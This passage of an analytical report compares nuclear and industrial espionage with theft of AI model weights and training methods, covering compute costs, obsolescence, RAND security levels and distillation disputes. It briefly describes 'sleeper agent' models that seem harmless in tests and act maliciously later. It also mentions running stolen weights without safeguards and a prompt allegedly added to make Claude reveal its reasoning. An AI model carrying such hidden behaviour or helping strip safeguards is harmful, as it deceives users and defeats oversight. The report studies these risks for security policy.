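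MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their argument. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff had access to the Los Alamos documents. These failures are little evidence of how hard copying is, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of bomb core.

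### Fogbank

The United States has also had trouble reproducing its own technology. Fogbank is a secret material used in some American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The government stopped making it at the end of the 1980s, then closed and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Engineers found a promising process in March 2007, but the material had problems in final tests. An emergency effort that September also failed. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that success took about another year and $69 million.

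The cause turned out to be a missing impurity (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Curating the Stockpile*). One of the original ingredients had contained it, but modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that Fogbank needed it.

The workers succeeded because their supplies happened to contain impurities the process needed. Nobody knew this, so strictly speaking the workers had no tacit knowledge to withhold. A spy who stole the full recipe in the 1980s could have followed it exactly and failed, and recruiting one of the workers might not have helped.

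People disagree about how much of the delay in producing Fogbank to blame on lost knowledge. Congress's auditors said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, had kept few records and lost almost all its expert staff. In answers published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied forgetting the recipe but admitted that the departures had made it harder to build a new plant. The Center thought that the auditors' report blamed poor planning and management at least as much. Bad management can explain why the work started late and went slowly, but not why material from an apparently correct process failed its tests.

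### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan's uranium programme is the strongest challenge to the view that experienced people are indispensable. A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins about a thousand times a second. The spinning slightly separates the uranium gas inside, leaving more of the heavier isotope near the wall and more uranium-235 near the middle. Each machine separates so little that a plant needs thousands, and a badly balanced cylinder can tear itself apart.

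Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering company in 1972. The company served Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch plant, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and took charge of the country's main enrichment effort the next year. His organisation first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978 and was making weapons-grade material by the mid-1980s.

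The drawings gave Pakistan designs that Dutch and German engineers had spent many years developing, but they left gaps. After returning home, Khan wrote to a former colleague to ask, among other things, what voltage to use, and for how long, when etching the bearing on which the cylinder turns. Anyone who knew the answers could have put them in a letter, so he lacked codified knowledge here.

European suppliers filled many of the larger gaps. A Dutch company sold Pakistan thousands of steel tubes for the spinning cylinders, Swiss companies sold valves and gas-handling equipment, and a British company sold devices that controlled the speed of the motors. Many of these sales were legal at the time. A buyer can use a finished part without having the skill to make it, so the purchases deserve much of the credit, though the buyers relied on Khan's inside knowledge to decide what to order and from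 whom.

Khan's contribution is harder to judge, because he spent decades promoting himself as the father of the Pakistani bomb. He knew metals, had seen working centrifuges and could recognise the right parts. But he had not run an enrichment plant, and other Pakistani engineers had to learn to balance the machines and keep them running. He was much like the informants who knew all the details of the TEA laser but had never built one. Pakistan succeeded anyway, because its government was willing to pay for parts and for years of trial and error.

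Comparing Pakistan with India gives a rough idea of how much time Pakistan saved. India had a larger nuclear establishment and started centrifuge work in the early 1970s, but announced only in 1986 that it had enriched uranium, eight years after Pakistan's first success. That gap probably overstates the time saved, because India used plutonium for its bombs and was in less of a hurry to enrich uranium. Pakistan also needed a bomb design, and American officials believe that China gave it a tested one in the early 1980s.

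Khan's network later sold Libya centrifuges, parts, drawings and a bomb design. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had never enriched any uranium. Pakistan had a core of trained nuclear scientists and engineers, while Libya had very few. Libya may also have been less determined, but Cohen and Levinthal's model would predict this difference in outcomes between two recipients with similar material and very different research bases.

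### Rebuilding, writing down and hiring

Recipients can recover tacit knowledge by trial and error, as Pakistan did with its centrifuges and the Soviet Union with its explosive charges. How much time and material this takes depends on how much each failed attempt uses up. A physicist can rebuild a small laser every few days, but a bomb programme with only enough plutonium for one test can't learn through failed tests.

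Knowledge also becomes easier to write down as a technology matures. A few years after the TEA laser appeared, Collins came across an unusually detailed article on how to build one, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. Weapons laboratories try to preserve their knowledge through both written records and training. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of training staff and a research centre that preserves records.

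A state that can't extract what an expert knows can sometimes hire the expert, as France hired British artisans in the eighteenth century. This supports the idea that people have knowledge that isn't in documents, but it also means a secret isn't safe just because nobody has written it down.

The most serious objection is that "tacit knowledge" can be used to explain any delay. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of the other things a nuclear programme needs, including fissile material, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A shortage of any of these could delay a bomb. Before attributing a delay to tacit knowledge, a historian should be able to identify the missing skill and show that work was stuck until someone supplied or rediscovered it. The case of the capacitor lead in the TEA laser meets this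 standard, but the date of the British bomb does not.

The tacit knowledge theory would be in doubt if recipients with capable engineers, good suppliers and complete files, but no contact with experienced people, regularly finished as quickly as similar recipients who had that contact. The Soviet atomic bomb is close to an example, because its designers were ready by the time the plutonium was.

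## What a thief of AI model weights would hold

Physicists who had every published detail of the TEA laser still couldn't build one without help. Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't have to build anything, because the weights are the finished product. A thief of weights would therefore skip the step that delayed most attempts to use stolen designs. But the thief would get only one model, which would soon be out of date, and could use it only as widely as the available chips allowed.

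### Weights and blueprints

| Property | Blueprint of a machine | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy | Drawings copy exactly, but machines built from them vary | Every copy is identical |
| Manufacturing | Needs factories, materials and skilled workers | None |
| Time to first use | Usually years | Possibly days, with the right software and chips |
| Checking | Redo the calculations, or build one and test it | Run it on problems with known answers |
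| What the owner loses | Nothing visible | Nothing visible |
| What it explains | How the parts fit together | Little about how the developer made it |

The biggest difference between stealing hardware and stealing weights is that copying weights requires no manufacturing. A copied file contains exactly the same numbers as the original, whereas Soviet engineers, who had whole B-29s to measure, still had to adapt the design to what their own factories could make.

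Stolen weights are also easier to check than a stolen bomb design. Khariton's team had to redo the calculations for the American bomb to make sure the sketches were genuine. A thief could give the stolen model a few hundred problems and, if the owner had released the model, compare its answers with those from the public version. This would show what the model could do, but it wouldn't rule out hidden faults. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built to seem harmless in tests and behave maliciously later. The article presents them as a way for China to sabotage American systems. An owner who expected a theft could use the same trick against the thief, much as the CIA supplied Line X with altered chips.

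A spy can also steal a blueprint without leaving anything missing, by photographing it and putting it back. A company can cut off a customer of its online service, but it can't take back a copied file. Pierre Stock, a vice-president of the French AI company Mistral, said in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that it was much harder to cut off access to a model once copies of its weights were all over the internet. He was arguing for publishing weights, but his point also applies to stolen ones.

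Weights reveal little about how their developer produced them. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), an attacker might be able to infer a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But the file doesn't include the training data or a record of failed experiments. The report therefore distinguishes the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights from the ability to build new models, which stolen methods can provide.

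### Running one copy

Mistral Large 4 shows roughly what it takes to run a large model. Mistral put the weights online on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so nobody needs to steal them. Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the numbers set during training. About 52 billion of these are active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The rest are idle because the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only four of them and one shared expert at each step.

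Two short calculations give the storage and the work:

- Storage = 1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte each = 1.05 terabytes
- Work per token = 2 × 52 billion active parameters = 104 billion operations

The factor of 2 counts roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. Some reports on the preview version gave 49 billion active parameters, which would give 98 billion operations.

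The model uses only about 5 percent of its parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all the parameters in memory. Memory therefore determines the smallest machine that can run the model well. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Mistral also offers a compressed version that stores most parameters in half a byte each. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, this file takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips, which works out to about 150 gigabytes per chip.

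The software company Unsloth has compressed the model to as little as 233 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive desktop computer. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse the compressed model performs. A thief without enough memory for the full model could compress the stolen weights in the same way.

Renting four data-centre chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $140,000 a year. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. That price may include a profit or a discount, and Mistral can spread the cost of its machines over many customers, so a thief with one lightly used machine would probably pay more per word. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. RAND converted this to about $0.0065 per word, but must have meant per thousand words.

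### Serving millions, and the cost of training

Running the model for a whole country would take far more chips. Suppose a four-chip machine produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 432 million a day. If ten million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, they would need 200 billion tokens, which would take about 460 machines (1,850 chips) running at full capacity all day. Handling peak hours would take more. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents to do research or write software would also be limited by the number of chips it had.

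Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters. Training a model like Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take as much computation as generating 60 trillion tokens. The single four-chip machine would take about 380 years to generate that many, while the service with ten million users would take 300 days.

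Stealing the weights would therefore save a recipient with a few machines almost all of the computing. A recipient that ran the large service for a year would save a little under half (300 / 665), and that share would shrink with each further year of service.

Training a model also costs much more than the calculated cost of one run. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A thief would avoid paying for both the failed experiments and the final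 run.

### Does compute play the part of uranium?

The Soviet bomb designers had to wait years for plutonium after they received the American design, and a shortage of compute might seem likely to delay a thief of weights in the same way. Spies can't copy chips or uranium, and governments can restrict exports of both.

The Soviet Union could not build a bomb from the stolen design until it had produced the minimum amount of plutonium. By contrast, four chips are enough to run one copy of Large 4, and almost any state with a serious AI programme could find that many. A shortage of compute would therefore hardly delay the first working copy, but it would limit how many copies the state could run at once. How much this limit matters depends on the use. An intelligence agency looking for weaknesses in foreign computer networks might do a lot with a hundred machines, while a government that wanted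 to raise productivity across its economy would need many thousands.

Stealing weights would also spare a thief the enormous amount of computing needed to train the model. In this respect, stealing them is more like stealing plutonium than stealing a bomb design, which still leaves the thief to produce the plutonium. A country short of chips could use the ones it has to run the stolen model rather than to train one of the same quality.

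The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese developers could get around American chip controls by stealing a model and transferring its abilities to smaller, cheaper models. This is partly right, because smaller models need less computing to run. But transferring the abilities also takes computing, as does serving many users, so the controls would still limit what China could do with the stolen model.

### What the file leaves out

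RAND says that, besides the weights, a thief needs only compute and the architecture. That is about right for getting the model to answer questions, but the owner's product usually includes more.

Software for running models is often free. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* explains how to run Large 4's 675-billion-parameter predecessor on one machine with eight chips, using a few lines of commands. A secret model might have an unusual architecture that the public software can't handle. Unless the thief had also stolen the code to run it, their engineers would have to write that code, which could take a capable team weeks or months.

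AI companies also connect their models to tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this surrounding software, often called scaffolding, among the techniques that improve a finished model's results. A stolen copy might therefore perform worse than the owner's product at first.

Safeguards may not come with the weights either. Mistral warns that the protections in its online service do not automatically carry over when customers run the model themselves, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Replacing them is extra work for a business, but a state that wanted the model for cyberattacks might prefer to have no safeguards.

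Test results suggest that a thief who could run OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards might get abilities that ordinary customers can't buy. In a table of cybersecurity scores in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Astra has the highest score on one test, 37 percent, but 0 percent on another, where Large 4 has 82 percent. According to a note, Astra declined some tasks, which probably explains the zero. Many models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training would come with the weights. But RAND considers it eminently feasible for someone who has a model's weights to abuse it without restrictions.

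### How quickly the weights lose value

Owners keep improving their models after a theft, so stolen weights go out of date. The 6 October 2026 preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 28 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mistral trained it for three more weeks, and the published version scored 41 percent, according to Lautier. A thief who took the preview's weights on 6 October would have had an inferior version by the end of the month.

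A single theft can save a thief at most roughly the time by which it trails the model's owner, minus the time it takes to put the model to use. The Cipher Brief, probably writing in 2025, cited experts who put Chinese AI only 7 to 10 months behind American AI. Suppose a thief is 7 months behind, needs a month to get the stolen model working, and would otherwise advance at the same pace as the owner. It would have matched the stolen model on its own in 7 months, so the theft saves it 6 months.

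The thief's distance from the owner then depends on what it does next:

| Months after the theft | No theft | One theft, no improvement | Improves the stolen model at half the owner's pace | Improves it at the owner's pace | Steals again every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

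If the thief steals one model and doesn't improve it, the advantage disappears after 7 months, when the thief's own models catch up with the stolen one. If the thief improves the stolen model at half the owner's pace, the advantage lasts until month 13. Stealing every 6 months reduces the thief's average lag behind the owner from 7 months to 4, although the lag grows to almost 7 months just before each new model is ready.

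A thief that could improve the stolen model as fast as the owner does would stay only a month behind. This is the least likely case, because the thief would need the training methods, staff and compute of a leading developer. It also assumes that the thief was behind because it started late, not because its research was slower.

An unreleased model would be worth more. If the owner was going to release it in three months, stealing it now could gain the thief up to three more months. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the greater risk, partly because companies use some of them to speed up AI research. If a stolen model also sped up the thief's research, the effects could last after the model was out of date. Nobody has shown how large those effects would be, and they would again depend on having chips to run many copies.

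The lag is hard to measure. For a state without a leading developer of its own, the right comparison is the best open-weight model, which it can download for free. Large 4 scored 38 on a general index of ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, the best of them 46. But Large 4 had the highest score on one of the cybersecurity tests. A country relying on open-weight models could therefore be far behind the leaders in most fields and level with them in the one it cared about. An average lag of 7 months doesn't show how much a theft would add to a particular military or commercial project. Developers also report some of the scores themselves, and they choose which ones to advertise.

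A stolen model can become too expensive to be worth running even while it still works well. Tom's Hardware reports that the Large 4 preview cost $1.13 per task on the Artificial Analysis index at the list price, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model, cost $0.13. A thief with an expensive model might switch to a cheaper public one before its own researchers had caught up.

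### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report focused on weights because they combine the results of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and compute. It also described weights as easier to protect than most other secrets. Unlike an architecture, they are too large for an engineer to memorize. A developer can keep them on a few closely monitored systems and physically limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying the 1.05 terabytes of Large 4 would take about 12 days.

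The report defined five categories of attacker, which it called operational capacities, and five security levels, each a set of measures that should be enough to stop the matching category. The hardest threats to stop include high-priority operations by nation-states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scheme to training methods and other technical insights, describe it as a way to work out what it would take to protect a given asset from a given attacker. The levels don't determine which models deserve protection. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights.

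Both reports rely heavily on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first and consulted 20 for the second. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for a list of precautions, but it can't show how often a company at a given security level would lose its weights to a determined state.

In 2024 RAND judged that developers could not yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and introduce. The 2026 report doesn't say what level any particular company has reached.

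### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The known cases of model weights getting out are mostly leaks. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved state espionage.

The Cipher Brief lists two other security failures at leading developers. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. As the article describes them, neither case involved the weights of a frontier model.

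As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the owner would still have the original file and might never discover the copy, and a state running a stolen model would have good reason to keep it secret.

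## What stolen AI training methods would be worth

Stolen weights go out of date because most thieves can't improve them as fast as the owner does. Stolen training methods could help thieves keep up, since a developer can use them to produce new models. But a method saves computing only when someone trains a model with it, so its value depends heavily on the recipient's chips and staff.

### What there is to take

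| Material | How much of it is written down | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that fit in a sentence | All of it, and staff can remember it | Code, settings and test runs |
| Code and settings | Nearly all | Similar chips, or engineers to adapt the code |
| Data and training environments | All, though the files may be huge | Compute to train on them |
| Failed experiments | Some, in logs and messages | Judgement about whether the same thing would fail again |
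| Chip designs and cluster know-how | Designs well, operating skill poorly | A chip factory, or thousands of chips |

Training environments are simulated tasks, with automatic scoring, on which a model practises.

A training idea can be very valuable even if an employee could explain it in one sentence over the telephone. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making models larger. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this change made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

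Other ideas are of little use without the right settings. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older training procedure, was much worse than its successor for language models. A 2025 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that the right settings almost closed the gap. A thief who had heard only the idea might have tried it, got poor results and given up.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a compute multiplier

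If an old method needs C operations to reach a given performance and a new one needs C / m, the new method's compute multiplier is m. Suppose a developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train its next model. A stolen method that halves the computing needed has a multiplier of 2, so the developer could reach the performance that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations with the old method. For training, that is as good as doubling the number of chips.

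Estimates of past progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that all improvements to language-model training between 2012 and 2023 had a combined multiplier of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a multiplier of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. They compare this with 2.83 times a year from the earlier study, although 22,000 over eleven years works out to about 2.5 times a year. They also cite an argument that the earlier estimate may be ten times too high.

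Time saved depends on how fast the recipient would have progressed anyway:

years saved = ln m / ln g

Here g is the yearly growth in the recipient's effective compute without the theft, which is the growth in its computing budget multiplied by the improvement in its methods. The budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year. Using 2.1 for methods, a stolen multiplier of 2 would save:

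| Recipient | Budget growth per year | Combined growth (g) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands as fast as notable developers have | 4.1 | 8.6 | 4 months |
| Doubles its computing each year | 2 | 4.2 | 6 months |
| Gets no additional computing | 1 | 2.1 | 11 months |

The recipient without new chips saves the most time because it has no other quick way to double its effective compute. These figures hold only if training compute is the bottleneck and the recipient would not soon have developed the method on its own or read about it.

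A thief who takes several methods can't work out their combined gain by multiplying the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested separately, training became 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

The same study found that some methods help more in larger training runs. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the performance target got harder, and extrapolating to 2023 computing levels gave 352 times. For small training runs, all the improvements since 2012 combined gave a gain of less than 100 times.

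Stolen methods whose multipliers shrink with less computing would be worth less to a rival short of chips. For example, if a method's multiplier is 8 for its owner and halves with every tenfold cut in computing, a rival with a hundredth of the owner's computing would get a multiplier of only 2.

Two facts make it uncertain how well this applies to China. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the large figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. China's leading developers are also not small by the study's standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 250 times the study's figure for 2023.

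A secret method can also be more valuable if it helps only in large training runs. It may look useless in small tests, so a developer with few chips could easily miss it or be unwilling to risk a large run on it. Learning that the method had worked for someone else would remove that risk, much as the American test did for Soviet designers choosing a bomb design.

### Rebuilding a method from a description

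A thief who gets only a description of a training method, rather than code that can be run, has to rebuild the method. Researchers have tested how well AI systems can do this.

In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. They graded the attempts against detailed checklists drawn up with the papers' authors, and the best agent averaged 21 percent. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates scored 41 percent after 48 hours, while the best AI system tested on those papers scored 27 percent. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) notes that two of the agents improved little after the first hour. That study used a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it, so a high score would not show that a replication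 worked.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) set an easier task. Volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to match the next record. It could also receive hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. An agent with hints is in a position close to that of a thief who has a working system and has stolen the idea for improving it. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

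Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The scores are therefore less useful as evidence of what AI systems can do now than as evidence that a description leaves out a lot of work.

Human experts also find gaps in published methods, but can fill them quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a paper on how it trained the model, but not the training code or data. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) applied the published learning procedure to a smaller model. The team's first attempt scored 30 on a mathematics competition, against 47 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. After changing several details of the procedure, the team scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. Their paper appeared about two months after DeepSeek's, so stealing the code would have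 saved them about two months at most. A team that had never seen DeepSeek's paper would have gained more from the code.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented case of an insider taking AI training technology is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, whose documents described plans to reproduce and upgrade Google's computing platform.

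A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had government ties. The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year.

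Most of what Ding took would be hard to use without a lot of hardware. Chip designs are useful only to a company that can get the chips made, and cluster software only to one with a large cluster. Software written for Google's chips would also need changes to run on others. An established Chinese chip designer might have learned more from the stolen files than a new company could. The convictions don't show that Zhisuan built anything with the files.

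### Distillation

Distillation, like reverse engineering, starts from a rival's finished product. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, but it can't see the code, data or experiments that produced the rival's model.

The answers can still replace some of the work of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers using its Claude models to write examples for their own models to imitate, create practice tasks and grade other models' answers. The number of examples can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes Shanghai researchers who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But Alibaba had already trained that model on a vast amount of other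 text. Distillation adds skills to an already capable model, so the developer still needs the compute to build that model first.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning before answering.

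The White House made similar accusations in an April memorandum, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". But it acknowledged that the resulting models lacked the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In September, three federal agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported.

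China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a normal practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That is a reasonable defence of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the allegation that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

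It is also unclear whether this was espionage for the state. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage companies to use distillation but don't instruct them to distil American models.

Nobody has established how much the practice sped up Chinese AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic can count the requests to its own service, but it can't tell how good the models would have been without them. It also competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. The best evidence would be a comparison of two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without, but none of the accused companies appears to have published one.

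### When the technology supplies the missing skill

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model architectures, according to Infobae. If so, Claude was doing some of the work of Alibaba's engineers, which is different from distillation. An AI model can write code, run experiments and explain an unfamiliar program, whereas a stolen bomber could not help Soviet factories learn to build bombers.

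Spies can use the same help with other stolen technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian hackers who used Claude throughout their operations and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days of reverse engineering, they had recovered its architecture, parts list and suppliers. That is quick, but manufacturing a product takes much more than knowing what is in it.

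A recipient may be able to get some of its absorptive capacity from AI systems instead of building it all through its own research. In the numerical example based on Cohen and Levinthal's model, a recipient doing 2 units of research gained 5 units of knowledge from a theft, while one doing 18 gained 25. If AI agents could supply the equivalent of the missing 16 units, the weaker recipient would gain as much from the theft as the stronger one. The recipient could rent an AI system or download an open-weight model, so it would not need to steal one.

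AI companies report that their systems already do much of this work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made those ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

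These figures don't show that research has sped up by nearly as much. More than half of the OpenAI system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security (September 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported the same month. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

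The last finding was that the agents could do the engineering but not produce research good enough for the experts. This is less reassuring about theft than about research in general, because someone with stolen methods already knows which ideas worked, and engineering may be most of the remaining work.

Test runs would still limit how much time AI could save. Suppose that adapting a stolen method takes a team four months of programming and two months of test runs on its few available chips. An AI system that made the programming four times as fast would cut the total from six months to three. Even instant programming would leave the two months of test runs, and the AI system might have to share the chips with them.

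## Arguments from these precedents to AI policy

Most published arguments from past espionage to AI policy rely on a single case, the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb. Their historical premises are mostly sound, but the inference from the bomb to AI is often weaker, partly because several of the arguments deal mainly with stolen ideas rather than stolen weights.

### Does scale make spying matter less?

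*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 report, argues that spying on AI developers will matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, current techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers just make their models large enough. The argument has three steps:

1. If progress comes mainly from scale, the leader is ahead because it has more hardware and is willing to spend more.
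2. Spies can't copy hardware or money.
3. Stolen ideas about algorithms would therefore do little to help a rival catch up.

The report adds that spying matters a great deal when a rival lacks a simple idea. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives an example. By 1940 Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium with graphite or heavy water, and had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 spies reported that British and American scientists were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then almost immediately found the arrangement that works, a lattice of separate uranium lumps. German physicists had no such hint and first tried a lattice in February 1945.

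The second premise fails for stolen weights, which spare the thief the cost of training. That saving grows with the size of the leader's training runs. If the scaling hypothesis is true, stolen algorithms are less valuable but stolen weights are more valuable, at least to a thief with enough chips to run them.

The report allows exceptions even for ideas. Spies could usefully pass on how the leader chooses its data or assembles its computing power, but would find it much harder to pass on research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth pursuing.

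### The Korean War

The same report argues that a small gain in time can have large consequences. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. The report concludes that without espionage, the war would have been substantially more likely to start later or not at all.

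The dates fit this argument. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test, so a delay of a year would have left Stalin without a tested bomb when he made his decision. Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviets at least a year.

It is less certain that the bomb changed Stalin's mind. The report itself cites Gordin's view that Stalin did not think nuclear weapons were very important strategically, although he knew how much the Americans valued them. By 1950 the communists had also won the Chinese civil war and most American troops had left South Korea, so Stalin might have agreed to the invasion even without the bomb.

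*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also claims that even a small gain in speed is strategically significant if a technology is truly transformative. The Korean case supports the narrower claim that a few months matter when a government makes an important decision in that time that depends on having the technology. Getting a powerful AI model six months early could matter greatly during a military crisis but very little at another time.

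### Narrower leads and greater hostility

The report's case for preventing AI espionage is based on a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are close together in the race. Espionage tends to strengthen all three conditions, so the report expects it to increase the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival.

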